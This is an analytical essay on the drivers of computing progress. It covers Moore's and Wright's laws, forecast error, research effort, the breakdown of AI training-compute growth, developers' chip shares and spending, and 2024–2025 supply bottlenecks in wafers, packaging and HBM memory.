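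The cause was already visible in 2001. Slides by Intel's Stefan Rusu (2001) show that each generation used to cut the supply voltage to about 0.7 times its previous value, but newer generations cut it only to about 0.85 times. Rusu assumed that clocks would become 1.5 times as fast each generation. With that speedup, twice as many transistors per unit of area and 0.7 times the capacitance, the old voltage reduction keeps power per square millimetre roughly constant. The new one raises it by about 52 percent per generation, to about 3.5 times its original level after three generations.

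The same companies, working from the same roadmaps, reached their size targets early and missed their speed targets by a wide margin. Coordination could get suppliers to deliver finer lithography at the same time, but it couldn't lower the voltage without increasing leakage. Chipmakers could have reached somewhat higher speeds with expensive cooling, so the exact speed at which chips leveled off was partly an industry decision. But they missed the speed targets mainly because of physical limits, which shows that shared target dates alone can't sustain a trend.

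### Why time and experience look alike

The main rival to a time trend is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aeroplanes in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

c = B x^−w

Here c is the cost of one unit, x the number of units made so far, B a constant, and w a measure of how fast costs fall with experience. A common interpretation is that costs fall because workers and engineers learn by doing. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) describe cumulative production as a proxy for the total effort put into a product.

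Now suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = A e^(gt), where A is its starting value. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = B A^−w e^(−wgt)

If production grows exponentially at rate g, a law of experience with exponent w implies that cost falls exponentially with time at rate wg, which is the generalized form of Moore's law. When cost falls at rate m, a law of time with rate m and a law of experience with w = m/g therefore fit the data equally well. Nagy and colleagues credit this point to the economist Devendra Sahal and find that production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of their 62 technologies.

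The two laws can still give very different forecasts. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of a transistor fell by 39 percent a year over 38 years of data. Suppose, for illustration, that the cumulative number of transistors made had doubled every year, so that cost also fell by 39 percent per doubling. If cumulative production now doubles only every two years, the law of time still predicts a 148-fold fall in cost over ten years, while Wright's law predicts a 12-fold fall.

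Causation can also run backwards, from cost to production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Let cost fall at rate a for outside reasons, let demand grow at rate d on its own, and let each 1 percent fall in price raise demand by ε percent. If experience has no effect at all, production grows at the rate aε + d, and a forecaster who fits Wright's law will find

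w = a / (aε + d)

With a = 0.2, d = 0.1 and ε = 1.5, w is 0.5. The data then appear to show that cost falls by 29 percent with each doubling of production, even though none of the fall comes from experience in making the product.

### Hindcasts

Nagy and colleagues fitted six formulas to the early years of cost data for their 62 technologies and compared the forecasts with later costs. This kind of test, called a hindcast, can show how well a formula forecasts even when it can't show why. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula based only on annual production, which represents economies of scale, was slightly worse for short-term forecasts. Differences between technologies affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

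A formula that combined time and experience fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the group left it out of the final comparison. Poor forecasts are to be expected when two inputs move together, because the fit can divide the effect between them almost arbitrarily, and a small change in the data can produce a very different division.

Wright's law also had the advantage of known production figures, which a real forecaster lacks. It predicts cost from cumulative production, so using it for a future year requires forecasting production first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, and that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Averaging the two therefore gives little protection against error.

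Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year adds the average change plus a random shock. A shock in one year shifts the starting point for all later years, so errors accumulate. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

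Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes used, and τ the number of years forecast ahead. The τ term accounts for future shocks adding up. The τ²/m term accounts for error in the estimated average rate of change, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The fraction in front corrects for estimating K as well.

For transistors, K is 0.24, and 38 years of data give 37 yearly changes. The typical error of a ten-year forecast is then

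0.24 × √(36/34 × (10 + 100/37)) ≈ 0.88

This is in natural logarithms, so it corresponds to a factor of 2.4 in either direction. The central forecast is that costs will fall 148-fold, with a range from 62-fold to about 360-fold.

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as predicted but were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the typical transistor error to a factor of 3.3, which is still only about 2.4 years of progress at the transistor's usual pace. For solar panels, whose costs fell much more slowly, the same calculation gives about 7.5 years.

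Moore's law held up in a shorter test, described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods. Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the counts for 2014 to 2018 fell within the forecast's intervals. Four years is only about two doublings, so the test would have detected a sudden stop but could easily have missed a gradual slowdown.

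The random-walk model is poor at predicting sudden stops. Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula puts the chance that transistors would be no cheaper after ten years at less than one in ten thousand. Yet the consultancy figures cited in Asterisk show that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. If those figures are right, the formula badly underestimated the risk for transistors, even though it worked well across 53 technologies. It calculates the risk from the size of past shocks and has no term for a physical or economic limit that the technology hasn't reached yet.

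### A war as a natural experiment

To separate the effect of experience from that of time, researchers need a period when production did not grow smoothly and was driven by something other than falling prices. Lafond and colleagues found such a period in American arms production during the Second World War. The military bought what it needed for the war, so production rose very quickly, levelled off and then fell.

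One of their examples is Ford's M-20 armoured car. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling even as monthly output fell. Cumulative production can explain this because it kept rising, but economies of scale can't, since they should have raised the labour needed per car when output fell.

Data on a single product still can't separate the effect of experience from a time trend, because cumulative production and time both only increase. Lafond and colleagues therefore pooled many products whose production rose and fell at different times. They estimated how much cost changed with cumulative production and how much it changed each month regardless of production. In the table, the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production comes from their estimated coefficients.

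| Data | Number of series | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of cost decline due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | 7 | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also puts them in "roughly similar proportions". This is much better evidence that extra production itself lowers costs than a smooth trend can provide. The exact split is less certain because nobody recorded how much experience manufacturers had before the war, and other reasonable assumptions about it could raise the time trend's share to about 70 percent. The contract-price result is the weakest, because the effect of experience disappears if each category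 has its own time trend.

The results also don't carry over easily to chips. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, while Moore's law depends on replacing the design and the manufacturing process every few years. The closest equivalent in chipmaking is probably the improvement within one process node, as a factory learns to produce fewer defective dies. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly data on research spending, so they would have attributed the effects of research to experience if it increased along with production, or to time if it increased steadily.

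### Research effort per doubling

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort directly. They added up research spending by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives a rough count of researchers. They then defined research productivity by

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

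The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. Transistor counts doubled about 22 times, so each doubling took roughly 14 percent more research effort than the one before.

These results rule out the idea that a fixed number of researchers kept Moore's law going. Physical limits can't fully explain the rise in research effort, which began in the 1970s, when Moore judged chips to be far from any limit set by the size of atoms. The industry had presumably begun to use up its easier ideas long before it approached such limits.

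The effect of holding research effort constant depends on why research productivity falls. If it falls because denser chips are harder to improve, density would rise about 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold, and by the end of the decade it would be doubling every 3.3 years. This slowdown would not involve a physical limit.

Bloom and colleagues' calculation is a form of growth accounting, so it doesn't show what a given increase in research would have achieved. Budgets may have risen because each generation of chips was harder to develop, or because growing chip sales brought in more money. Some of the research also went into lower power consumption or new functions, which a count of transistors leaves out. If that share grew over time, the true fall in productivity was smaller than 18-fold.

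### Intel without AMD

Competition might also set the pace. For decades, Intel and AMD were the two main makers of processors for personal computers. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) tested whether Intel would have slowed down without a rival. It used a structural model, a set of equations for how firms and buyers make decisions. In the model, both firms choose prices and research spending, and consumers decide whether to replace the computer they already own. Goettler and Gordon fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004, then ran it again without AMD.

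Processor quality improved 4.2 percent faster with Intel as a monopolist. Because processors last for years, a monopolist competes with the chips it has already sold and must offer something better to persuade their owners to buy again. It can also charge more for each improvement, which makes research more profitable. The higher prices still left consumers worse off by about $12 billion a year.

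The 4.2 percent increase in the growth rate is small. It would shorten a two-year doubling time to about 1.92 years and make chips roughly 16 percent better after a decade. The direction of the effect is surprising, but its size may matter more to a forecaster, since it suggests that removing a major competitor would hardly have changed the trend.

A structural model can describe a market that never existed, which none of the trend data can do, but if a monopolist becomes complacent in a way that the model doesn't include, the simulation won't show it. The model also measures the quality of processors rather than the density of transistors, and equipment makers and other chipmakers contributed to that density. The result is weak evidence about NVIDIA, which doesn't make its own chips and sells many of them to a few very large customers.

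### Was Moore's law a self-fulfilling plan?

Companies may have kept Moore's law going because they all expected it to continue. Mollick describes how predictions based on the law became production goals, and research takes so long that chipmakers must choose their targets years ahead. A company that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts on schedule had to do the same or lose customers, and its suppliers had to plan for the same date.

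The figures on research effort fit this explanation well. If research budgets had grown independently of how hard ideas were to find, there would be no obvious reason for the two to offset each other for over forty years. The offset makes more sense if the industry treated the doubling as a target and spent whatever was needed to meet it. Better chips could also have increased sales and so funded more research without any target, but that doesn't explain why the rate stayed so close to a doubling every two years.

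Transistor costs also fell unusually steadily. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies tend to have larger yearly fluctuations. Their two fitted curves imply that a technology improving as fast as the transistor should have a K of 0.31 or 0.40, but the transistor's was 0.24. However, memory chips, which came from the same industry and whose half-pitch was the roadmap's main measure of progress, had a K of 0.38, higher than either curve implies for their rate of improvement. Gluts and shortages in the memory market may explain this, but the comparison gives little support to the idea that roadmaps made costs fall steadily.

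The best argument against the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling plan is that exponential improvement is common. Costs fell roughly exponentially in acrylic fibre, polystyrene and Japanese beer, none of which had a famous law setting a target. The industry also missed the roadmap's clock-speed targets, which had the same status as its feature-size targets. Moore's forecast changed when the technology did, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy should have kept the number of components per chip doubling every year after 1975.

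A shared plan probably helped keep the doubling time near two years and get suppliers ready together, but it could do so only while smaller transistors were physically possible and worth paying for. If companies kept the rate constant by spending more on each doubling, the trend would look just as smooth shortly before they reached the most they were willing to spend, so its smoothness doesn't show that this limit is far off.

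## Splitting the growth of training compute into chips, spending and time

Better chips account for only part of the growth in AI training. According to Epoch AI, the computation in the largest training runs grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, far faster than the speed of a chip. Developers also bought more chips and ran them for longer on one job. To measure each contribution, growth accounting takes logarithms, which turn the product in the compute identity into a sum:

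ln(growth in compute) = ln(growth in chip speed) + ln(growth in number of chips) + ln(growth in running time)

### Three growth rates since 2018

Epoch AI took the models in its database that came out from 2018 onward and were among the ten most compute-intensive at release. It dropped those that developers had only fine-tuned from an earlier model, which left 63. It then fitted an exponential trend to each factor. For chip speed, it used each chip's peak in the number format the developer trained with, or in the most likely format if the developer hadn't said.

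The uncertainty estimates come from a bootstrap. Each of its 500 rounds draws a new sample from the 63 models, allowing repeats, and fits the trends again. The ranges below leave out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the results.

| Factor | Growth per year | Bootstrap range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
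| Length of run | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 | |

Each share is the logarithm of one growth factor divided by the sum of all three. For chip speed, that is 0.34 / 1.29, or 27 percent. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The three rates multiply to 3.65 rather than the 4.17 measured directly. The gap comes from missing data. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each trend is based on a different subset. Among models for which all three values are known, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, close to the direct measurement. The gap still affects the shares, because if the number of chips accounted for all of it, that number would have grown 1.93-fold a year and its share would be 46 percent.

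Utilization, the remaining term in the compute identity, hardly changed, and Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models. In those, utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, which accounts for 7 percent of the total growth in training compute, with a range that includes zero.

The results change little if the sample is the top five or top fifteen models instead of the top ten, although among the top five the number of chips accounts for 48 percent of growth. Starting the data in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6 times a year, probably because the extra year captures more of the switch to tensor cores. None of these checks corrects for secrecy, since a bootstrap can only resample models with published details, and there is little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025.

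### Freezing one factor at a time

The same rates give a first answer to what would happen if one source of growth stopped.

| What stops growing | Growth in compute per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 640-fold |
| Speed per chip | 2.59 | 116-fold |
| Length of run | 2.38 | 77-fold |
| Number of chips | 2.16 | 47-fold |
| Number of chips and length of run | 1.41 | 6-fold |

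If the number of chips stayed fixed, training compute would still grow about 2.2-fold a year, as long as runs kept getting longer. If run length also stayed fixed, growth would come only from faster chips, and the growth that now takes five years would take 19. Extrapolating chip speed alone would therefore badly underestimate past growth, while extrapolating total compute mostly assumes that developers will keep buying more chips and running them for longer.

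### The same growth in dollars and megawatts

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues measured AI supercomputers instead of training runs. They collected public information on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, estimated cost and power where owners hadn't reported them, and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up.

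| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 | 1.25 to 1.43 |

About half of the growth in performance comes from using more chips and half from using better ones. If the growth is instead divided between spending and performance per dollar, spending accounts for 70 percent, because it rose 1.9-fold a year while performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold. Both splits are correct, but they differ because hardware cost per chip rose by about 19 percent a year. A faster chip that costs more counts as technical progress in the first split but partly as extra spending in the second. The second split is the right one for estimating what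 would happen if budgets stopped growing.

If the electricity supply to the largest sites stopped growing, their performance could likewise rise only as fast as performance per watt, which improves by about a third a year. Pilz and colleagues found that nearly all of that improvement came from more efficient chips, because cooling and power conversion already wasted little.

Growth in machine performance, combined with longer training runs, roughly matches the growth in training compute. Among company-owned systems, performance grew 3.0-fold a year, measuring each system at its fastest number format. Runs got 1.4 times longer each year, which brings the combined growth to 4.2-fold a year. The two datasets overlap, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. The largest company systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training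 runs needed.

The paper's best evidence for the role of money is that leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while those of governments and universities grew 1.9-fold. Both groups could buy from the same chipmakers, so technical progress can't explain much of the difference. Pilz and colleagues attribute the rapid growth primarily to a surge in AI investment.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. If the trends continue to 2030, the leading system would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. The leading system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts. So far the pace has increased, with the record capacity of a single data centre doubling every seven months since August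 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, compared with every nine months in the 2019–2025 data.

### Why the shares don't measure causes

Buyers decide how many chips to order partly based on how good the chips are, so the 27 percent of growth attributed to faster chips isn't necessarily the share that would disappear without them.

Suppose the price of a chip stays the same, so that a faster chip makes computing cheaper, and suppose developers use ε percent more computing for every 1 percent fall in its price. Now let chips stop getting faster:

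- If ε is 1, spending doesn't react. The accounting answer is right, and compute grows 2.59-fold a year.
- If ε is 1.5, cheap computing had been attracting extra money. Without it, developers buy fewer chips, and compute grows only 2.18-fold.
- If ε is 0.5, developers make up for part of the lost speed by buying more chips, and compute grows 3.07-fold.

Faster chips account for 27, 40 and 13 percent of the growth in these three cases, respectively, although the historical data are the same in all of them.

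Some evidence suggests that ε is above 1. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the cost of computing as plummeting while total spending keeps climbing, because usage rises faster than costs fall, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. But AI models also became much more useful over the same period, which would have raised spending even at constant prices, so the rise in spending can't be used to work out ε.

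Scarcity pushes prices up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) puts the rise in spot prices since February at over 40 percent, and large buyers pay more than the spot price. Google reportedly pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $900 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, about twice the spot price. Some of the growth in spending therefore bought no extra computing. Because chips are scarce, rivals would take any that one developer gave up, so freezing one developer's purchases is very different from freezing everybody's.

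Chip speed has mixed causes too, since design choices such as tensor cores contributed to the 1.41.

### How long a training run can usefully last

Longer training runs supplied a third of the growth. Run length is the cheapest factor to increase because it requires no additional chips or power, but it has an economic limit. A developer who starts a very long run is committed to the methods and chips available at the time, and a rival who starts later with better ones can finish first or get more out of the same money.

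*The Longest Training Run* (2022) turned this into a calculation. A developer with a fixed budget has to finish by a deadline D and chooses a starting date S. Performance per dollar improves at rate g, so chips bought at S deliver an amount proportional to e^(gS), and they run for a time D − S. The total is

compute = constant × (D − S) × e^(gS)

Starting a training run later gives better chips but less time to use them. For a run that starts at S and ends at D, total compute is largest when D − S = 1/g, whatever the deadline, where g is the annual rate of improvement. If only hardware improves, g is 0.281 and the best run lasts about 43 months, which is too long to constrain any developer.

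Better algorithms also make each operation worth more, and their growth rate adds to that of hardware. Epoch AI later used 3-fold growth a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware price-performance:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

The 90 percent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the total rate, so if it slowed to 2-fold a year, the limit would rise to about a year. Runs longer than the limit are physically possible but not worthwhile. OpenAI trained its game-playing system OpenAI Five for a total of 296 days, or nearly ten months.

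The training time of the largest language models had been growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, so Epoch AI expected it to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Developers probably don't reason this way. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* tested the model on 95 past runs and found that the average run used a GPU released two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the performance per dollar. Developers who were delaying runs to get better chips would be unlikely to use such old ones. New chips appear every year or two, so postponing a three-month run by some weeks usually gains nothing. The model also charges the full price of the chips to one run, although the owner can reuse them. An Epoch AI researcher replied that developers mostly weigh improvement during training against the disadvantage of releasing late, but still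 expected a limit of about a year. That seems fair, because the critique weakens the model's explanation more than its estimated limit, and a fear of releasing late would also keep runs short.

Epoch AI's list of training times shows what happened next.

| Model | Published | Days of training | Training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
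| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

On the available evidence, the largest training runs stopped getting longer in 2023, at about three months, well below the calculated limit. If run length had kept growing 1.4 times a year, GPT-4's 95 days would have become about 180 by the time of Grok 3. The list includes no later language model from OpenAI or Google, and none from Anthropic, so longer runs may have taken place since without outsiders knowing.

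Growth in training compute didn't slow down. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is 4.3-fold growth a year with no contribution from longer runs. The accounting counterfactual, which held run length fixed, gave 2.38-fold growth a year. Two models from different companies are weak evidence for a growth rate, but the comparison shows how far off a counterfactual can be when developers respond to one factor stalling by increasing the others.

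### The share of the world's chips

A developer can get more chips in two ways. The industry can make more, or the developer can take a larger share of those that exist. The number of chips in the compute identity is therefore a product too:

chips in one run = chips in the world × developer's share × fraction of its chips on that run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, 16 million were in operation and OpenAI's share was 11 percent; if it takes two, 12 million were in operation and the share was 14 percent.

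Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five developers. The shares in the last column assume the one-quarter delay.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
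| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its data-centre power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used NVIDIA's sales mix to convert this to chips and got 17-fold growth in computing power over the two years, or about 4-fold a year. A second method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), based on cloud spending, gives nearly the same total for 2025 but a higher one for 2024, so it puts growth in 2025 at 3.2-fold, compared with 4.5-fold from the data-centre power figures.

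The world's stock of AI compute grew about 3-fold in 2025. At that rate, a developer whose compute grows 4-fold a year is gaining share, and once it has no share left to gain, it can't grow faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and grow 4-fold a year while the world's stock grows 3-fold. Their joint share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80 percent within five.

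The headroom may not last that long. World capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the computing power behind a 20 percent share grows 4-fold a year while world capacity grows 2.6-fold, the share doubles in 19 months and reaches 100 percent in under four years. No two companies will get all the capacity, since others need chips to run recommendation systems and smaller models, so the slowdown would come earlier and more gradually.

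Some of this reallocation needs no new chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal increased Anthropic's compute by that amount without adding to the world's total.

Companies also decide what fraction of their chips to use for one training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of initial training to continue the hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT generations. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2024 could have done this in about 75 days. But that would have left no chips for customers or other research, and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, had been a disappointment. A year later, OpenAI's larger fleet could have completed the same run in about 17 days.

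### Compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI

The latest figures concern money. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at 4-fold a year and that of OpenAI's at 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The annual figures that Epoch AI has collected from press reports and company statements are:

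| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | not given |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| 2026 | almost $40 billion a year, at the third-quarter rate | about $50 billion planned |

Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure spending at $7.3 billion, based on leaked figures from before its stock-market listing.

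Revenue now covers much more of this spending than it did. Anthropic's compute spending rose steeply but fell as a share of sales, from 251 percent in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). A good part of the future growth is also under contract. Anthropic expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, about 80 percent of which it can't cancel. But it can leave its arrangement with SpaceX, which costs about $3.1 billion a month, from early 2027 with 90 days' notice.

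Spending on compute can grow faster or slower than training compute because some of the chips serve customers. OpenAI devoted about a quarter of its compute spending to running finished models in 2024, and used about half of its compute for that in 2025. If its total compute grew 4.5-fold that year, the part left for research and training grew only about 3-fold. Anthropic seems to keep a larger share of its compute for its own use. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the share of its capacity serving paying customers at about 25 percent.

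Prices matter at least as much. AI chips have historically given about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year, and at that rate a fourfold increase in spending buys 5.2 times as much compute. If rental prices instead rise by 30 percent, the same increase buys 3.1 times as much. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. In May, Epoch AI had expected growth of about 70 percent. Whether the extra money buys more chips or only raises their price depends on how quickly the supply chain can expand.

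## What supply-chain data show about current bottlenecks

TSMC makes nearly all of the leading-edge logic wafers used for AI processors and does the CoWoS packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If one of these inputs runs short, spending more on the others produces no more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each input went to four American designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) in every quarter of 2024 and 2025.

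### From chips sold to wafers used

None of the four publishes how many wafers or memory stacks it uses, so Epoch AI works backwards from sales. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation starts with the number of chips of each type sold in a quarter, which Epoch AI infers largely from revenue. Three formulas convert chips into inputs:

logic wafers = chips / (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

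packaging wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in dollars = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

Yield is the share of units that work. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package ruins the die and memory already attached to it. As an illustration, if a wafer holds the dies for 30 chips, 70 percent of the dies work, and packaging succeeds 97 percent of the time, a million chips need about 49,000 logic wafers. Epoch AI puts typical die yields at 50 to 85 percent. As yield rises across that range, the number of wafers needed falls from about 69,000 to 40,000.

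Factories use these inputs weeks before the finished chip goes on sale. Epoch AI assumes a lag of 10 weeks for logic wafers and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. Because a quarter has 13 weeks, Epoch AI assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers behind one quarter's sales, and about two thirds of the packaging and memory, to the quarter before.

It then adds chips that companies had made but not yet sold. NVIDIA's inventory was worth $21.4 billion in January 2026 and reportedly included about 700,000 H200s. Another 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the H20s designed for China, became unsellable when the United States tightened its export rules in April 2025. These chips had all already used wafers, packaging and memory.

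The last step is to divide by the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue for each process node. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.0 billion from 3 nm wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and if TSMC has 90 percent of the world's capacity, the world total is about 445,000. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end estimates. The midpoints imply about 645,000 packaging wafers in 2025, of which NVIDIA used an estimated 377,000, or 58 percent. For HBM, Epoch AI divides one manufacturer's HBM revenue by its market share.

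### How far to trust the shares

Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI must estimate the mix of chips sold, which is hardest when a new generation is replacing an old one. Inventory is just as uncertain because NVIDIA doesn't disclose which products it has in stock or how close they are to being finished. Epoch AI assigns all the unfinished products to the fourth quarter of 2025, although the balance sheet dates from late January, so its figures for that quarter may be too high. It counts no inventory for Google and Amazon, so it probably underestimates their use.

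The estimates also depend on the assumed delay. Epoch AI's methodology puts the four designers' share of leading-edge logic in 2025 at about 10 percent and their share of packaging at 87 percent. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which assumes a 16-week delay for logic, gives about 12 percent and over 90 percent. Differences of this size don't affect the main conclusions, but a change of two or three points from one quarter to the next is weak evidence of a real shift.

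JP Morgan estimated that NVIDIA used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 187,000. Epoch AI also says that its estimates of AMD's and Google's shares agree with SemiWiki's, but this check is less independent because SemiWiki is one of the sources for the capacity figures Epoch AI divides by to get those shares.

Epoch AI doesn't calculate all the shares the same way. For packaging, it divides the wafers used by the number TSMC's lines could process, so a share near 100 percent means the lines were full. For HBM and logic, it divides by what manufacturers sold. A 97 percent share of HBM sales shows who bought the memory, but it would be just as high in a glut. Evidence of HBM scarcity has to come from other data, such as rising prices and manufacturers having sold their whole output in advance.

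### Packaging, memory, then logic

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS capacity | Four designers' share of HBM sales |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q2 2025 | 83% | not given |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was the first bottleneck. In the winter of 2024–2025, the four designers used almost all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then nearly doubled that capacity over 2025, and the designers' share fell to about 85 percent. That share is an average across CoWoS versions. The older version had some spare capacity by mid-2025, but the version that Blackwell needs was still in short supply.

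HBM then became the tightest input, though the first jump in the designers' share mostly reflects export controls. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before American restrictions took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks that month. Buyers other than the four designers bought about $2.65 billion of HBM in the fourth quarter of 2024 and only $0.94 billion in the next quarter, while the four designers' purchases rose from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion. If other buyers had kept buying at the same rate, the four would have had 68 percent of the market in early 2025 instead of 85 percent.

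Higher demand caused the rise later in 2025. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the H200, and NVIDIA also made more chips. Its HBM purchases nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole market doubled. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

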